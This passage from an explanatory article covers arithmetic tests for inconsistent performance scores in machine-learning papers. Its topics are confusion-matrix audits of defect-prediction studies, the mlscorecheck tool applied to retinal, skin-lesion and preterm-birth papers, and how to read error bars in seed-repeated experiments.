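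The first two rules carry the opposite risk, that a correct result will fail. If a model wrongly flags 10 of the 5,566 defect-free modules in PC2, its false positive rate is 0.0018, which a paper would print as 0.00. The formula then gives zero as the share of defective modules, and the result breaks rule 2 unless the checker allows for rounding.

Rule 1 can fail in a similar way. When Bowes and colleagues rebuilt the matrix for Elish and Elish's KC3 result, one cell came out as −0.0002. This is less than a tenth of a module below zero, and they attributed it to rounding. According to *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, DConfusion handles rounding, but neither the audit nor the review behind it states a margin for rule 1. That rule accounts for almost two-thirds of the failures, and some of the 171 could be false alarms. The auditors published their data, so readers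 can recheck them. Fazekas and Kovács later replaced fixed margins like these with an exact test.

#### How the errors were spread

The 262 failures came from 16 papers. One paper had 165 of them, two others had 30 and 19, and the remaining 13 had 48 in total.

The percentage of inconsistent results is a poor guide to the field because a single paper had 165 of them. Li and colleagues compared ordinary publishers with "predatory" ones, which critics accuse of publishing papers for a fee with little or no review. Among the results they could check, 73% from predatory publishers were inconsistent, against 6% from ordinary publishers. But the paper with 165 inconsistent results must have come from a predatory publisher, since all the papers from ordinary publishers had only 88 in total. The difference disappears when papers are counted instead of results. Of the checkable papers, 6 of 14 from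 predatory publishers had an inconsistent result, as did 10 of 21 from ordinary publishers. Peer review at ordinary journals and conferences doesn't seem to have caught these errors.

The audit also checked whether papers that ran more than one significance test had corrected for doing so. If researchers run 100 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, about five will come out significant even when there is no real effect, so they need a stricter threshold. Twelve papers had run more than one test, and seven of them had not fully corrected for this. One of the seven also had an inconsistent matrix. Counting that paper once, 22 of the 49 papers (45%) had errors.

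The audit relied on a convenience sample, and all 49 papers used a particular family of methods, so the figure may not hold for machine learning in general. The audit also does not explain the errors. Its authors planned to contact the researchers but had not done so when they published.

### Slips in the audits themselves

The 2019 audit itself contains inconsistencies. The text gives 823 as the number of results with too little information to check, while a table gives 715. The number of consistent results also differs between the two, and the table's total still comes to 2,456, so adding up the table doesn't reveal the problem. Li and colleagues give 823 throughout for the same data, so 715 is probably the mistake.

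The text of the audit also says that "22 out of 35 papers contain demonstrable errors". Thirty-five is the number of papers whose matrices the auditors could check, and their table shows errors in only 19 of those, 16 with an inconsistent matrix and three with only the statistical mistake. The other three papers with errors were among the 14 whose matrices they could not check, and the text mentions just one of these three. The figure in the abstract, 22 out of 49, agrees with the table.

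Published formulas can also contain errors. The 2012 paper by Bowes and colleagues has two misprinted equations, which Bowes corrected in the thesis. One is the formula for calculating d from the error rate. Anyone who applied the misprinted version to the 2005 result above would get 18.4% instead of 20.4%, and might accuse Seliya and colleagues of an error they hadn't made. Li and colleagues print a false negative rate in one formula where a false positive rate belongs.

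The people who made these slips were writing about this kind of error and must have expected readers to check their numbers, so one or two inconsistencies in an ordinary paper are no reason to suspect anything worse than carelessness. A paper with 165 inconsistencies gives more reason for suspicion, although a single wrong spreadsheet formula could have caused them.

### Results that nobody can check

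The 2019 audit could not test 823 of its 2,456 results, about a third, because the papers reported too few scores or unsuitable ones. A common unsuitable score is the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises how a model performs as its threshold for flagging a module varies. Each threshold has its own confusion matrix, and the AUC isn't enough to recover any of them, so the audit can't detect errors in a paper that reports only this score.

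More recent papers still leave out a lot. For *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026), Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues took a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023. Shepperd and several others in the group had also worked on the 2019 audit. The group looked for nine kinds of problem, including misleading scores, missing data and papers behind a paywall, and found 427 problems, with at least one in every paper but one.

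The new audit did not repeat the matrix test, which is listed among its limitations. Its 427 problems are therefore not comparable with the 262 inconsistent results, and the audit cannot show whether impossible numbers have become rarer.

A checker would have little to work with. Of the 83 papers where a measure of spread was relevant, such as a standard deviation, only 32 reported one, so the rest have no error bars to test. Only 19 of the 101 papers linked to their code, so if a number fails a check, an outsider usually can't find out why. Links to data were more common, but in 24 of the 67 papers that had links, at least one was broken.

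The choice of scores is also a problem. Of the 97 papers that classified modules as defective or sound, 53 reported AUC but only 10 reported specificity, from which the false positive rate can be calculated.

This audit also contains errors. One table lists 59 papers as not reporting spread, but if 32 of the 83 papers report it, the number should be 51.

Destefanis and colleagues recommend that authors publish all their confusion matrices. In their sample, the typical paper tests five models on ten datasets and reports three scores for each pair, which makes 150 numbers. If the paper states how many modules each dataset has and how many are defective, readers can fill in each matrix from the true and false positives. Publishing those two counts for each of the 50 results would add only 100 numbers and let readers recalculate all 150 scores.

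## Retinal and skin image papers: testing several scores together

Medical imaging researchers often test their models on public image sets, so a checker can look up the number of positive and negative cases. Knowing these numbers, which were often uncertain in software defect papers, makes a stricter test possible. Fazekas and Kovács (2024), in *Testing the consistency of performance scores reported for binary classification problems*, drop the fixed margins of the earlier audits and look for whole-number counts that reproduce every printed score. They had described the same test in a 2023 preprint with the same title.

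### Searching for two whole numbers

Let p be the number of positive cases in the test set, such as malignant moles, and n the number of negative ones. (Elsewhere n is the size of the whole test set, which here is p + n.) The number of true positives, tp, and the number of true negatives, tn, then determine the whole confusion matrix, because the false negatives are p − tp and the false positives are n − tn.

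The printed scores are consistent if at least one pair of whole numbers, tp from 0 to p and tn from 0 to n, reproduces them all to within rounding. The simplest way to check is to try every pair.

Kovács and Fazekas (2023), in *mlscorecheck*, give an example with 100 positives and 1,000 negatives. The model has an accuracy of 0.8464, a sensitivity (the medical name for recall) of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.4894. There are 101 × 1,001 = 101,101 pairs to try, and only one fits, 81 true positives and 850 true negatives:

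- accuracy is (81 + 850) / 1,100 = 0.8464;
- sensitivity is 81 / 100 = 0.81;
- F1 is 2 × 81 / (2 × 81 + 150 + 19) = 0.4894.

If the printed accuracy were 0.8473, all three scores would pass when tested one at a time, because 932 correct out of 1,100 rounds to that value. But the sensitivity requires 81 true positives, which leaves 851 true negatives and gives an F1 of 0.4909. This differs from the printed F1, so no pair of true positive and true negative counts fits all three scores.

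### A faster search

Trying every pair is practical for up to about 10,000 cases. Image researchers often treat every pixel as a case, and an image with 10,000 positive pixels and 90,000 negative ones has about 900 million pairs. Fazekas and Kovács therefore go through the possible values of only one count and calculate the other. If the positives are the smaller class, the steps are:

1. Start with tp = 0 and work up to p.
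2. For each printed score, solve its formula for tn. Accuracy gives tn = accuracy × (p + n) − tp, and F1 gives tn = p + n + tp − 2tp / F1.
3. Put both ends of the score's rounding interval into the formula, which gives a range for tn. This is called interval arithmetic.
4. Look for a whole number between 0 and n that lies in all the ranges. If there is one, the scores are consistent and the search can stop. If no value of tp produces one, they are inconsistent.

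Sensitivity doesn't depend on tn, so it simply rules each value of tp in or out.

In the example above, with tp = 81, tn must lie between 849.93 and 850.15 to match the accuracy, and between 849.91 and 850.05 to match F1. Both ranges contain 850. With tp = 80, the accuracy would require 851 true negatives and F1 about 853, so the checker can reject that value without testing the sensitivity. For the image with 100,000 pixels, the search takes about 10,000 steps instead of 900 million.

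These ranges allow each score to be off by 0.0001. Ordinary rounding to four decimals causes an error of at most 0.00005, but Fazekas and Kovács use the wider margin in their examples because some authors cut off the extra digits or always round up.

### The mlscorecheck package

The two researchers released the test as a free Python package called mlscorecheck. For a single test set, it supports 20 scores:

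- accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive value (positive predictive value is another name for precision);
- balanced accuracy, the F-score for each class, the unified performance measure, the geometric mean, the Fowlkes–Mallows index, markedness and informedness;
- the positive and negative likelihood ratios and the diagnostic odds ratio;
- the Matthews correlation coefficient, Cohen's kappa, the Jaccard index and the prevalence threshold.

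All of these scores are functions of the same four counts, so one search can test any combination of them. The list does not include the area under the curve, which was very common in defect papers.

The package also has ready-made settings for ten public medical datasets, which save the checker from looking up the counts.

### Errors in the published examples

Fazekas and Kovács illustrate their test with 1,000 positives and 6,000 negatives. The printed scores are an accuracy of 0.6801, a negative predictive value (the share of negative predictions that are right) of 0.9401 and an F1 of 0.4004. They report that these scores fit 743 true positives with either 4,031 or 4,032 true negatives. Both pairs fit the negative predictive value and F1, but they give accuracies of 0.6820 (4,774 / 7,000) and 0.6821, not 0.6801.

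No pair of true positive and true negative counts fits the scores as printed. An accuracy of 0.6801 requires 4,760 or 4,761 correct predictions, and the only pair that also fits the F1 is 748 true positives and 4,012 true negatives. That pair gives a negative predictive value of 0.9409, which does not match the printed value. With an accuracy of 0.6821, the search finds exactly the two pairs that Fazekas and Kovács report, so 0.6801 is almost certainly a typing error. It appears in both the preprint and the journal version.

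Both versions also have an example with 40 positives, 70 negatives and an accuracy of 0.927. Fazekas and Kovács write that if there are 30 true positives, there must be 72 true negatives. But there are only 70 negatives. This doesn't affect the method, because the full search doesn't accept more true negatives than there are negatives, and other pairs, such as 35 true positives and 67 true negatives, do give an accuracy of 0.927.

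An error in their table of formulas could do more harm. The table gives the solution for each score, but for the prevalence threshold, a rarely used score, it gives tn = n(p − tp) / p, which doesn't include the score itself. In the example with 81 true positives out of 100, this formula gives 190 true negatives instead of 850. Anyone who programmed the test from the article would reject nearly every correct set of results that included this score.

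### Accuracy lies between sensitivity and specificity

A reader can do part of the joint test without software. Sensitivity and specificity are the shares of positives and of negatives that the model gets right. Multiplying each by the size of its class gives tp and tn, so

accuracy = (p × sensitivity + n × specificity) / (p + n)

Accuracy is thus an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the size of each class, so it must lie between them whatever the values of p and n. In mlscorecheck's *Binary classification* documentation, one example has a sensitivity of 0.22, a specificity of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.62. The documentation then changes the accuracy to 0.92 to show the test failing, and a reader can see that this is impossible because 0.92 is higher than both other scores.

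The check is much stricter when p and n, the numbers of positives and negatives, are known. mlscorecheck's *Introduction* gives a sensitivity of 0.8545 and a specificity of 0.9734 for 100 positives and 200 negatives. Accuracy should equal the average of the two weighted by class size, which is 0.9338, but the printed accuracy is 0.9567.

The formula is equivalent to the error-rate check from the defect papers, because each score here is one minus an error rate. Like that check, it can be rearranged to give the share of positives in the test set.

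The joint test still works on large test sets, where GRIM is useless, because accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity. With 100,000 pixels, every four-decimal accuracy is possible by itself. But suppose that 10,000 of the pixels are positive, the sensitivity is 0.7500 and the specificity is 0.9778. The accuracy then has to be 0.9550 or 0.9551, and someone who invented it without doing the calculation would almost certainly get it wrong. The test needs at least three scores, since sensitivity and specificity don't constrain each other.

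Accuracy must lie between sensitivity and specificity only when all three scores come from one confusion matrix. If researchers average each score over several images and the share of positives varies between images, the average accuracy can exceed both the average sensitivity and the average specificity.

### Blood vessels in the retina

DRIVE is a public set of 40 photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. People have marked the blood vessels in each one. A model labels every pixel as vessel or background, and researchers report its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity on the same 20 test images. The scores should therefore be comparable, and most papers rank methods by them.

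Each retinal photograph is a disk inside a dark rectangle. About 30% of the pixels lie outside the disk, and a model can easily classify them as non-vessel. Some researchers score only the pixels inside the disk, others score all of them, and most don't say which.

In an invented example of the effect, an image has 10,000 vessel pixels and 60,000 background pixels inside the disk, and 30,000 pixels outside it. A model correctly labels 7,500 of the vessel pixels, 58,000 of the background pixels inside the disk and all the pixels outside it.

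| Score | Inside the disk | All pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.7500 | 0.7500 |
| Specificity | 0.9667 | 0.9778 |
| Accuracy | 0.9357 | 0.9550 |

The model gains almost two percentage points of accuracy just from the way the researchers count.

Testing the scores together can show whether the researchers counted all pixels or only those inside the disk. Suppose a paper reports the scores in the last column. With a sensitivity of 0.7500 and a specificity of 0.9778, counting only the disk's pixels would give an accuracy of about 0.9453. The reported accuracy of 0.9550 rules that out but is consistent with counting all pixels.

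Kovács and Fazekas (2021), in *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation*, tested 100 papers under both assumptions. About 30% of the papers had scores that fitted neither assumption, and the rest had scores that fitted only one. The papers that used all pixels reported higher scores and so ranked higher. Kovács and Fazekas say this biased the rankings in almost all the papers.

There is no sign that any number was wrong in the papers that fitted one of the two assumptions. A sentence saying which pixels the researchers had scored would have prevented the confusion, and the test could recover this information from the scores.

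The papers that fitted neither assumption may contain errors, but some of the researchers may have counted pixels in a third way, for example after resizing the images or drawing the edge of the disk themselves. The audit shows that these scores don't belong in the same ranking as the others, but not that they are false.

In the abstract of the journal article, Fazekas and Kovács write that their tests have identified inconsistencies in more than 100 papers. Most of these must be papers that compared scores calculated in different ways, though a reader might assume that all of them printed impossible numbers.

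### Skin lesions

Fazekas and Kovács also tried the method on models that classify photographs of skin lesions, for example as malignant or benign. They took the ten most cited papers from a survey of the field. Three were unsuitable because two gave too little detail about their test data and the third was about outlining lesions rather than classifying them.

The other seven papers contained 139 sets of scores, where a set typically gives the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity of one version of a model. Thirty sets (22%) were inconsistent. As in the defect papers, most of the failures were in a few papers, with 24 of the 30 in just two. Two other papers had none. The remaining three had between one and three each, which Fazekas and Kovács attribute to typing errors.

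#### A paper in which every set failed

All 20 sets failed in a 2018 paper by Harangi, which used the ISIC2017 dataset. The dataset has three kinds of lesion: melanoma, seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth) and nevus (an ordinary mole). The paper reported separate scores for recognising melanoma and seborrheic keratosis, each against the other two kinds.

Some of the accuracies were higher than both the sensitivity and the specificity, so Fazekas and Kovács tried swapping accuracy and specificity. They also tried assuming that the accuracy for melanoma left out the seborrheic keratosis images. Neither attempt made the scores fit the stated test images, and they concluded that the scores were not comparable with those in other papers on the same dataset.

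The cause remains unknown, though the confusion matrices would reveal it. When every set of scores in a paper fails, a systematic difference in how the author calculated them is more likely than 20 separate typing errors, but the two researchers could only test the explanations they thought of.

#### An unusual weighting

In a 2020 paper by Al-masni, Kim and Kim, four of the eight sets failed, and the paper itself contained the explanation. The researchers had calculated each score twice, once with malignant lesions as the positive class and once with benign ones, and averaged the two results, weighted by class size.

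Under this scheme, the "sensitivity" is the average of the ordinary sensitivity and specificity, weighted by p and n respectively, which equals accuracy. The "specificity" is the same average with the weights swapped, and it has no common interpretation.

The weighting can change the scores a lot. Kovács and Fazekas give an example of consistent scores for ISIC2016, which has 75 malignant and 304 benign test images: accuracy 0.7916, sensitivity 0.2933 and specificity 0.9145. These scores correspond to 22 malignant and 278 benign images classified correctly. With the weighting, sensitivity would be 0.7916 and specificity 0.4163. A doctor reading the weighted figures would think that the model detects about four in five malignant lesions, when it misses 53 of the 75.

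A reader can spot this weighting without a search. If sensitivity equals accuracy, specificity must equal them too, apart from rounding. A paper that reports equal sensitivity and accuracy but a very different specificity can't be using the standard definitions.

#### How small an error the test can detect

Fazekas and Kovács measured the test's power on the skin datasets by simulation. They generated correct scores, changed the last digit of the accuracy by one, and counted how often the test detected the change. It detected every change when the scores were rounded to three decimal places.

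That result depends on the margin for rounding. On ISIC2016, sensitivity and specificity to three decimals determine both counts, and therefore the exact accuracy. If the checker allows only for ordinary rounding, an accuracy that is off by one in the last digit fails. With the wider margin that Fazekas and Kovács use in their examples, about half of these errors would pass. The wider margin avoids accusing authors who truncated their scores instead of rounding them.

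### The claim that there are no false alarms

Fazekas and Kovács say that their test cannot produce false positives, because it relies on arithmetic instead of statistics. The mlscorecheck documentation likewise gives the test a specificity of 1.0, and Kovács and Fazekas call the evidence from a failed test "indisputable".

The claim is true in a narrow sense. If the search is programmed correctly and finds no pair, then no pair exists for that test set, those definitions and that margin. But Fazekas and Kovács acknowledge that either the scores or the assumed experiment may be at fault, so the test can raise a false alarm about a paper that isn't wrong.

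The retinal papers show how this can happen. If a checker knew the number of pixels in each DRIVE image but did not know that scores can be computed on the disk alone, they would have classed every paper that scored only the disk as inconsistent, although none of those papers showed any sign of a wrong number.

The weighted skin scores are a less clear case. Fazekas and Kovács count them as inconsistent because they don't match the accepted definitions of the scores they are named after. But Al-masni and colleagues had described their weighting, and their numbers could have come from the experiment as described, so by that standard the failed check was a false alarm. Using standard names for weighted scores is a serious fault in a medical paper, but correcting it would mean relabelling the scores rather than withdrawing them.

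A checker can make mistakes even when the experiment is perfectly described. Typing 0.6801 instead of 0.6821 made the inventors' own example inconsistent.

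## Preterm birth papers: scores averaged over cross-validation folds

Small medical datasets rarely come with a separate test set, so researchers split the records into parts and use each part in turn for testing. The scores they report are often averages over these small test sets, and a check designed for one confusion matrix can wrongly reject them. Fazekas and Kovács extended their test to such averages and tried it on a paper about predicting premature birth. The test showed that the experiment was flawed, because the researchers had almost certainly tested their model on data in which most of the premature births were synthetic.

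### Near-perfect predictions

Electrohysterography records the electrical activity of the womb's muscle through electrodes on the abdomen. Doctors hope it can help predict preterm birth (before 37 weeks). A public dataset from 2008 contains 300 recordings, each from a different pregnancy. Of these pregnancies, 38 ended preterm and 262 at term.

Many papers reported almost perfect predictions on this dataset. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found 24 machine-learning studies that used it and judged that only three had evaluated their models soundly. Those three had much more modest results. For one of them, Vandewiele and colleagues give a sensitivity of 0.6842 and a specificity of 0.7133. The sensitivity is 26 out of 38, but no whole number out of 262 matches the specificity. The reported figure is probably the accuracy,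 mislabelled as specificity, since 214 out of 300 is 0.7133.

In 11 of the other studies, they suspected a mistake with oversampling. A model that always predicts a term birth is right for 87% of these recordings, and models trained on such lopsided data tend to neglect the rare cases. Oversampling counteracts this by adding synthetic preterm records. A popular method called SMOTE makes them by blending a real record with similar ones. Oversampling is legitimate if researchers set the test records aside first and make the synthetic records only from the training data. The 11 studies seemed to have oversampled before splitting the data.

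That leaks information in two ways. A synthetic record is nearly a copy of the real records it was generated from, so if one of those real records is in the test set and the synthetic one is in the training set, the model has practically been trained on the test record. Some synthetic records also end up in the test set, and they closely resemble records in the training set. A model can then get a high score by memorising the training data.

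Vandewiele and colleagues demonstrated the effect on pure noise. They generated 10,000 points with five random variables each and labelled a random 10% of them positive, so the area under the curve (AUC) should have been about 0.5, the score for guessing. It was 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before the split and 0.48 when they applied it after.

They then rebuilt all 11 studies, which meant programming more than fifty kinds of measurement from the signals. Where a paper left out a detail, they chose the most favourable option. Seven of the papers had reported AUCs between 0.89 and 0.99. The rebuilt versions came close to these figures only when they oversampled before splitting the data. When they oversampled after the split, the AUCs for all 11 methods fell to between 0.47 and 0.62.

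This evidence is strong but indirect, because it rests on the failure to get such scores in any other way, and producing it took a lot of work. One reviewer of the article remarked that such mistakes were quite obvious, yet many of the flawed studies had appeared in high-profile journals.

### Fold averages and pooled counts

In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the 300 recordings into five parts, called folds, of 60 each. They train a model on four folds and test it on the fifth, then repeat this until every fold has been the test set once. That produces five confusion matrices, and there are two common ways to turn them into one set of scores:

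- Add up the counts from all the folds and calculate each score once from the totals.
- Calculate each score separately for every fold and average the five results.

Sensitivity averaged over folds can differ a lot from pooled sensitivity when some folds have few positive cases. Suppose the folds contain 2, 4, 8, 12 and 12 preterm recordings, and the model misses only one, in the first fold. The pooled sensitivity is 37 / 38, or 0.974. The fold sensitivities are 0.5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.900.

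With larger and more even folds, averaged and pooled scores usually differ little, but the difference can still make an exact test fail. In an example from Fazekas and Kovács with about 100 positives and 200 negatives per fold, sensitivity is 0.7391 averaged and 0.7390 pooled. Precision differs more, at 0.7606 averaged and 0.7465 pooled. They note that neither method is the accepted standard and that papers often don't state which one they used, so a checker has to try both.

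Pooled counts are easy to test because they form a single confusion matrix, so the search described for the skin and retinal papers works with the totals for the whole dataset. Averaged scores are harder to test because each of the five folds has its own true positives and true negatives, which makes ten unknown counts instead of two. Averaged scores can also take more values. Pooled sensitivity on 38 preterm recordings has 39 possible values, compared with 239 when sensitivity is averaged over folds with 8, 8, 8, 7 and 7 preterm recordings.

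### The share of positives implied by the scores

Fazekas and Kovács tested one of the 11 papers, a 2017 study by Acharya and colleagues. It reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 from five-fold cross-validation.

A reader can do a first check by hand. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by class size, so the three scores together imply the share of positives in the test data:

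share of positives = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity)

Here that is (0.9733 − 0.9447) / (0.9733 − 0.9139) = 0.0286 / 0.0594, or about 48% (between 48.0% and 48.3%, allowing for rounding). But only 12.7% of the real recordings are preterm.

Acharya and colleagues mentioned oversampling the preterm records to 244, but it wasn't clear whether they used the extra 206 only for training or also for testing. With 244 preterm and 262 term, 48.2% of the records are positive, which matches the scores.

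If they pooled the counts, the scores even reveal the number 244 by themselves. With 262 term records, the implied share allows 242, 243 or 244 preterm ones, and only 244 can give a sensitivity of 0.9139. The complete set of counts is then:

- sensitivity 223 / 244 = 0.9139;
- specificity 255 / 262 = 0.9733;
- accuracy (223 + 255) / 506 = 0.9447.

The specificity would also fit the original data, because oversampling doesn't change the term records. But with 38 preterm records, identifying 34 correctly gives a sensitivity of 0.8947 and identifying 35 gives 0.9211, so the reported sensitivity would not fit.

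The formula for the implied share is exact only for pooled counts, so it can wrongly flag averaged scores. In the example with one missed case, specificity is 1, accuracy is 299 / 300 and average sensitivity is 0.900. The formula gives a share of 3.3% instead of the true 12.7%, even though the scores are correct.

That can't happen to the same extent if the researchers stratified the folds, giving each about the same share of positives. On the real data, this sensitivity and specificity with stratified folds would require an accuracy between about 0.965 and 0.967, well above the reported 0.9447. But Acharya and colleagues didn't mention stratification, so a conclusive test has to allow for uneven folds.

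### Testing every possible split

For the rigorous version, let fold i contain pᵢ preterm and nᵢ term recordings, of which the model gets tpᵢ and tnᵢ right. The averages then have to satisfy three conditions, each to within a margin for rounding:

- the average of tpᵢ / pᵢ over the five folds is 0.9139;
- the average of tnᵢ / nᵢ is 0.9733;
- the average of (tpᵢ + tnᵢ) / (pᵢ + nᵢ) is 0.9447.

Every tpᵢ must also be a whole number from 0 to pᵢ, and every tnᵢ a whole number from 0 to nᵢ. Trying every combination would take too long, because even five folds with ten positives and ten negatives each have more than ten billion combinations.

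Once the fold sizes are fixed, though, the conditions are linear. Each is a sum of the unknown counts multiplied by known numbers, with no unknown in a denominator. An integer-programming solver can then either find whole numbers that meet all the conditions or prove that there are none.

The paper doesn't give the number of preterm recordings in each fold, so Fazekas and Kovács ran the solver on every possible split. Each fold needs at least one preterm recording, because its sensitivity would otherwise be undefined. Ignoring the order of the folds, there are 918 ways to divide 38 preterm recordings among five folds of 60. The solver found no solution for any of them. The mlscorecheck package includes this test and uses the same three scores as its example.

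The solver isn't necessary here. All five folds have 60 recordings, so the average accuracy must be a multiple of 1/300 however the preterm recordings are distributed. The nearest possible values are 283/300 = 0.9433 and 284/300 = 0.9467, so an accuracy of 0.9447 is impossible for all 918 splits and for the pooled version.

The shortcut assumes the researchers ran the cross-validation once. If they ran it five times with different splits and averaged the results, 1,417 correct predictions out of 1,500 would give 0.9447. The accuracy would then pass the check on its own, and the checker would need the other two scores again.

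### A solution on the inflated data

Fazekas and Kovács repeated the search with 244 preterm records. There are about 2.6 million ways to divide these among the folds, but one solution is enough to show that the scores are possible, and the solver found one at the 962nd attempt:

| Fold | Preterm records right | Term records right | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
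| 1 | 1 of 1 | 96 of 101 | 1.0000 | 0.9505 | 0.9510 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 92 of 97 | 0.7500 | 0.9485 | 0.9406 |
| 3 | 38 of 40 | 59 of 61 | 0.9500 | 0.9672 | 0.9604 |
| 4 | 90 of 99 | 2 of 2 | 0.9091 | 1.0000 | 0.9109 |
| 5 | 96 of 100 | 1 of 1 | 0.9600 | 1.0000 | 0.9604 |
| Average | | | 0.913818 | 0.973232 | 0.944652 |

The records add up to 244 and 262, as they should. But the averages round to a sensitivity of 0.9138 and a specificity of 0.9732, which don't quite match the paper. They match only within the wider margin of 0.0001 that Fazekas and Kovács use. The split is also implausible, because a random division would almost never put a single preterm record in one fold and 100 in another.

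Neither problem undermines the conclusion, because a much more natural split fits better:

| Fold | Preterm records right | Term records right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 of 49 | 51 of 53 |
| 2 | 45 of 49 | 51 of 52 |
| 3 | 45 of 49 | 51 of 52 |
| 4 | 45 of 49 | 50 of 52 |
| 5 | 43 of 48 | 52 of 53 |

The averages here are 0.913861, 0.973295 and 0.944671, which round to the three printed scores. The folds are as even as 506 records allow, as stratification would make them.

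The reported scores are impossible on the original data but fit the oversampled data, whether the researchers pooled the counts or averaged the scores over folds. This arithmetic covers only the test records, so it doesn't show directly that the training data contained near-copies of them. But that normally happens when someone oversamples a dataset before cross-validating, and it agrees with what Vandewiele and colleagues found by rebuilding the study.

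### Where the fold test stops working

The test supports only accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy, which is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. Precision and F1 have unknown counts in their denominators, so their averages give nonlinear conditions. Solvers have no efficient exact method for nonlinear problems in general, and an approximate answer couldn't prove that no solution exists.

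Kovács and Fazekas write that their package can detect this misuse of oversampling from the scores alone, without rebuilding 11 methods. That is too optimistic as a general claim. They demonstrate it on one paper, and Vandewiele and colleagues compared seven of the 11 methods by AUC, which the test can't use. Those seven could be tested only if their papers also reported suitable scores.

Vandewiele and colleagues compared the other four papers by accuracy: 83.0%, 95.5%, 96.25% and 97.1%. The last is for the paper by Acharya and colleagues, so it must be a different result from the one tested above. If the researchers tested each of the 300 recordings once, in five or ten equal folds, only 83.0% is possible. The other three accuracies are a reason to look more closely, but they don't establish oversampling, because repeated cross-validation or a few discarded recordings could also explain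 them.

If a paper doesn't report how many cases of each class were in each fold, the check has to be repeated for every possible split. According to the mlscorecheck documentation, this is practical only when the smaller class has no more than a few dozen cases. Each extra fold adds two unknown counts, which makes the problem harder to solve and tends to make it easier for a wrong set of scores to pass. Five or ten folds are usually manageable. Repeating the cross-validation weakens the test further, and after 34 repetitions on 300 recordings, every four-decimal accuracy is possible. Researchers can make the test stricter by reporting the lowest and highest fold scores, which the solver can use as additional limits.

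To measure the test's power, Fazekas and Kovács simulated 1,000 sets of scores from data with 262 preterm and 262 term records, then tested them against the real dataset. The test caught 71% of the sets when the scores had four decimals, and fewer sets when the scores had fewer decimals. The article doesn't explain why the 71% is so surprisingly low. Even with the wider margin, only about 7 in 100 four-decimal accuracies are close enough to a multiple of 1/300 to pass, so accuracy alone should catch roughly 93%.

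A more basic limit is that these checks can't detect leaks that leave the counts unchanged. If researchers oversampled before splitting but removed the synthetic records from each test fold, they would be testing on the right 38 preterm and 262 term recordings, and their scores would pass every check in this section. The training data would still contain near-copies of the test recordings. Someone would have to read the code or rerun the experiment to find that mistake.

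## Agent-run experiments: error bars and the number of seeds

Repeating an experiment with different seeds gives several scores for one method, as cross-validation does. Researchers and research agents usually report these scores as a mean and a plus-minus figure, such as 85.0 ± 0.6. Both numbers come from the same counts of correct answers, so on a small test set the plus-minus figure can be impossible even when the mean is possible. Readers also can't always tell from a table whether some methods had fewer runs than others.

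### What the plus-minus figure can mean

Suppose k seeds give scores x₁ to xₖ, with mean x̄. The last column of this table uses the baseline from the invented results table near the start. That baseline scored 70.5, 71.0 and 72.0 in three runs on 200 examples.

| Quantity | Formula | Value in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sample standard deviation, s | √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (k − 1)) | 0.76 |
| Population standard deviation | √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / k) | 0.62 |
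| Standard error of the mean | s / √k | 0.44 |
| 95% confidence interval, half-width | t × s / √k | 1.90 |
| Sampling error over test items | √(p(1 − p) / n) | 3.20 |

The sample standard deviation estimates how much scores would vary across additional seeds, while the population standard deviation only describes the spread of the runs already done. Researchers often report whichever one their software computes by default. For k seeds, the Python library NumPy divides by k and pandas divides by k − 1, so the same three scores can give ± 0.6 in NumPy and ± 0.8 in pandas.

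The multiplier t in the confidence interval depends on the number of seeds. It is 12.7 for two seeds, 4.30 for three and 2.78 for five. Many authors use 1.96 regardless, which is right only for a large number of runs. Using 1.96 here would give ± 0.86, less than half the correct width.

The last row estimates how much the score would change if the test set contained other questions of the same kind, and it does not involve seeds. Here p is the accuracy, written as a proportion, and n is the size of the test set.

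The choice of error bar can change how a result reads. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on its own answers that matched its majority vote. Across three seeds, the model's accuracy on 60 AIME problems changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. An author could correctly report the mean change as +0.8 ± 2.4 (sample standard deviation), ± 1.4 (standard error) or ± 6.0 (95% confidence interval).

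### Telling them apart

A table's caption should explain what its plus-minus figures mean, but it may not. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the records of four research-agent systems, including one they had built. One of their tables gives errors for neural networks that solve the heat equation and describes the plus-minus figures only as "reported variation".

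Arithmetic can narrow down what the ± means. One entry in the table is 1.678 ± 1.784, and the errors being measured can't be negative. The standard error of non-negative numbers can't be larger than their mean, and it equals the mean only when every run but one scores zero. So 1.784 isn't a standard error, though it could be a standard deviation or the half-width of a confidence interval.

Sampling error over test items is the easiest kind of error bar to recognise, because it depends only on accuracy and test-set size. On the same test set, two methods with the same accuracy have the same error bar, and the bars widen smoothly as accuracy approaches 50%. Spread across seeds, by contrast, varies irregularly from row to row.

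If a paper prints the individual scores, a checker can calculate every version of the error bar and see which one matches. Printing three scores takes hardly more room than printing a mean and an error bar.

### The smallest possible spread

The sample standard deviation of a single run is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, so pandas returns a missing value. NumPy returns 0 by default, so "85.0 ± 0.0" may mean that only one seed finished. A non-zero error bar on a single run can show sampling error over the test items, but not spread across seeds.

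With several runs, the smallest possible disagreement is one run that gets one more answer right than all the others. The squared deviations from the mean then add up to (k − 1)/k. Dividing by k − 1 gives a variance of 1/k, so the sample standard deviation is 1/√k answers, or 1/(n√k) as a proportion of the test set. The other conventions follow from this one:

| Convention | Smallest non-zero value | In points, for n = 100 and k = 3 |
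|---|---|---|
| Sample standard deviation | 1 / (n√k) | 0.58 |
| Population standard deviation | √(k − 1) / (nk) | 0.47 |
| Standard error | 1 / (nk) | 0.33 |
| 95% confidence interval, using 1.96 | 1.96 / (nk) | 0.65 |
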